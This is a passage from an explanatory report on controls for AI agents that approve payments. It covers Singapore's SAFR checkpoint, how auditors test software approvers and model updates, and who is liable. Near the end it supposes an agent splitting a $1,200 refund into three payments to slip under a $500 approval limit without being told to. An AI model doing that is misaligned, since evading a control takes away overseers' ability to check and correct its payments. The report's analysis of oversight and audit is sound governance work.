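In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, proposed guidelines on managing AI risks. They would apply to every financial institution and set out MAS's supervisory expectations (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). Institutions would have 12 months to implement the guidelines after MAS issues them (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

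A later white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), gives more detail on approvals but has less force. MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published it on 3 July 2026. It covers agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments or approving credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it does not set supervisory expectations or anticipate future ones.

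SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which share a structured record called the governance envelope. The envelope contains what the agent intends to do, its reason and the supporting evidence. If a bank in Singapore used SAFR for a payment like the one to the pump supplier, the payment would go through these steps:

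1. The agent's proposed payment goes into the envelope, with the reason for it and evidence such as the invoice.
2. The agent identity component checks that the proposal comes from a registered agent and matches that agent's entry in the register. Nothing else happens until this check is complete.
3. The controls repository, the bank's own rulebook, supplies the rules that apply. These may come from the bank's policies, regulation, product rules or a customer's mandate.
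4. The disposition engine compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
5. The audit log records the decision. The bank can add entries to the log but not change old ones, and any tampering leaves signs.

The controls repository and the disposition engine together form a policy gate. A second party judges a payment only if the engine escalates it to a person, and the bank writes the rules for escalation. Those rules could escalate nothing, or escalate every payment to the employee who started the agent. The bank should have trusted software, rather than the agent, fill in the envelope.

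Two law firms give different impressions of how much SAFR matters. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* calls the checkpoint the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval (another name for maker-checker), with code replacing a person's judgement. The firm also expects MAS inspectors to ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS initiatives on AI began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped its supervision. That prediction is plausible, but it is one firm's opinion, and Baker McKenzie's reading does not support it. The comparison with four-eyes approval overstates what the checkpoint can do, because fixed rules cannot judge whether the company needs what it is paying for.

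The table applies the main texts to one case, in which agent A proposes the $18,400 payment at Okafor's request.

| Text | Force | Must someone other than Okafor approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act | Binding on companies with US-registered securities | No, if management's general authorisation covers the payment |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Binding on most of the same companies | No, but management must assess whether its controls work |
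| AC-5 and AC-3(2) | Binding on federal agencies that select them | Only if the agency's own list covers such payments |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | No, because paying invoices is not a listed use |
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | A person should approve a high-impact payment, but the text does not rule out Okafor |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | A person should approve, but the text does not rule out Okafor |
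| SAFR | Voluntary | Only if the institution's own rules require it |

### What an auditor would test

Even if no rule requires the water company to segregate agent A's duties, its auditor may indirectly force it to. Once management names Lindqvist's approval as a control that protects the accounts, the auditor has to test it. AS 2201 lists four ways to gather evidence: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. PCAOB staff warned auditors in 2013 that a sign-off on its own is little or no evidence that a review was effective.

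#### Whether the approver was independent

The auditor can sample payments and trace each one back to whoever started it. For every approver, human or software, the auditor then needs a list of the people who could change its instructions, switch it off or reset its login. If the person who started a payment is on the list for its approver, the approval does not count.

The auditor can also try a few forbidden approvals on a test copy of the system, such as Okafor approving her own request from a new session.

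#### Whether the control operated all year

An opinion on internal control under section 404 applies to the last day of the company's financial year. The control must have worked for long enough before that date for the auditor to test it, which may be less than a year. But an auditor who wants to rely on the approvals to do fewer other checks on the year's payments needs evidence that the approvals worked all year.

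Suppose someone switched off approvals for two weeks to clear a backlog. If payments are spread evenly over 50 working weeks, 4 per cent of them went out unapproved. A random sample of 25 payments would include no unapproved payments about 36 per cent of the time (0.96²⁵). The policy gate's change history would show the gap, provided that nobody could edit that history.

If the company already uses software to match approvals, instructions and bank payments, the auditor can check that the logs are complete and then use that comparison to test every payment instead of a sample.

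#### Whether a model update changed the control

Under AS 2201, an auditor can test a fully automated control once to set a baseline, then rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the company properly controls access and changes to it. This is allowed because such controls are not subject to human error from fatigue or distraction. A rule that blocks payments over $20,000 suits this approach well.

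A single test of a language model is not enough, because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Its supplier may also update it without any action by the company, as happened when the default classifier in Claude Code moved from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next. IMDA treats a model update as a material change that may need a full governance review.

The company should therefore record the model version and the instructions in force with every approval. It should also keep a set of planted bad payments and rerun them after each update. If the old version stopped 89 of 100 and the new one stops 80, the difference could be due to chance. The same percentage drop across 1,000 payments, from 890 to 800, is very unlikely to be. An auditor should treat the two versions as separate controls and require evidence for each from the months when it was running.

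#### Whether the approver caught planted errors

Repeating Lindqvist's check on real payments reveals little about his catch rate, because bad payments are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 60 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one bad payment. Planting errors solves this problem, but AS 2201 does not require it, so the company would have to run the test itself and show the auditor the results.

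The auditor would want to know who chose the errors, whether Lindqvist could have recognised them as a test, and how many of each kind he stopped. The company must remove the planted invoices from the ledger before it closes the books, or the test will misstate the accounts.

A poor result does not always mean a material weakness. If Lindqvist misses half of the wrong payments but an independent accountant finds those within a day by checking the bank statement, the company may still correct its accounts in time. But it may not get the money back, so a control that satisfies the auditor can still be too weak for the finance director.

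### Who answers when the approver is software

If a model approves a payment to a fraudster, the company normally bears the loss first. Software has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and under US law the company's bank often owes no refund.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a related argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. This was a small-claims decision about a chatbot's advice, so it does not bind courts elsewhere, but it suggests that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its software.

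Senior managers also remain responsible when a model approves payments. Under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they are responsible for its internal controls. IMDA's framework likewise states that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do.

The responsible person is harder to find further down. The six agencies describe several agents that together approve payments or update records, each handling a small part of the task. When the outcome is wrong, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The water company could name one person to answer for the gate's rules, another for how the approving model is chosen and tested,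 and a third for each payment that the model sends to a human.

One open legal question is how careful a company must be when it replaces a human approver with a model. A company might defend itself by citing Anthropic's experiment, in which the model stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. A claimant could answer that the company knew some bad payments would get through and paid no one to look for them. Courts have had little opportunity to decide between these arguments.

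The Securities Exchange Act forbids anyone to "knowingly circumvent" a system of internal accounting controls. Okafor probably violates this rule if she splits a $1,200 refund into three to avoid a $500 limit. If agent A does it without any instruction from her, it is doubtful that any person knew. Her position may change if she reads the log, notices the pattern and lets it continue.

The supplier's liability is also unsettled. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury and property damage, so it would not cover the water company's lost $18,400. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. The company's claim against a model's supplier therefore depends largely on the contract between them, and software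 contracts often cap what the supplier must pay.

IMDA recommends that the contract state each party's obligations, including security and performance guarantees, and that the company reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A company that relies on a supplier's model to approve payments could ask for notice before each update, access to the old version while it tests the new one, and records detailed enough for its auditor. If the supplier refuses, the company can still use the model to reject payments and leave final approval to Lindqvist.
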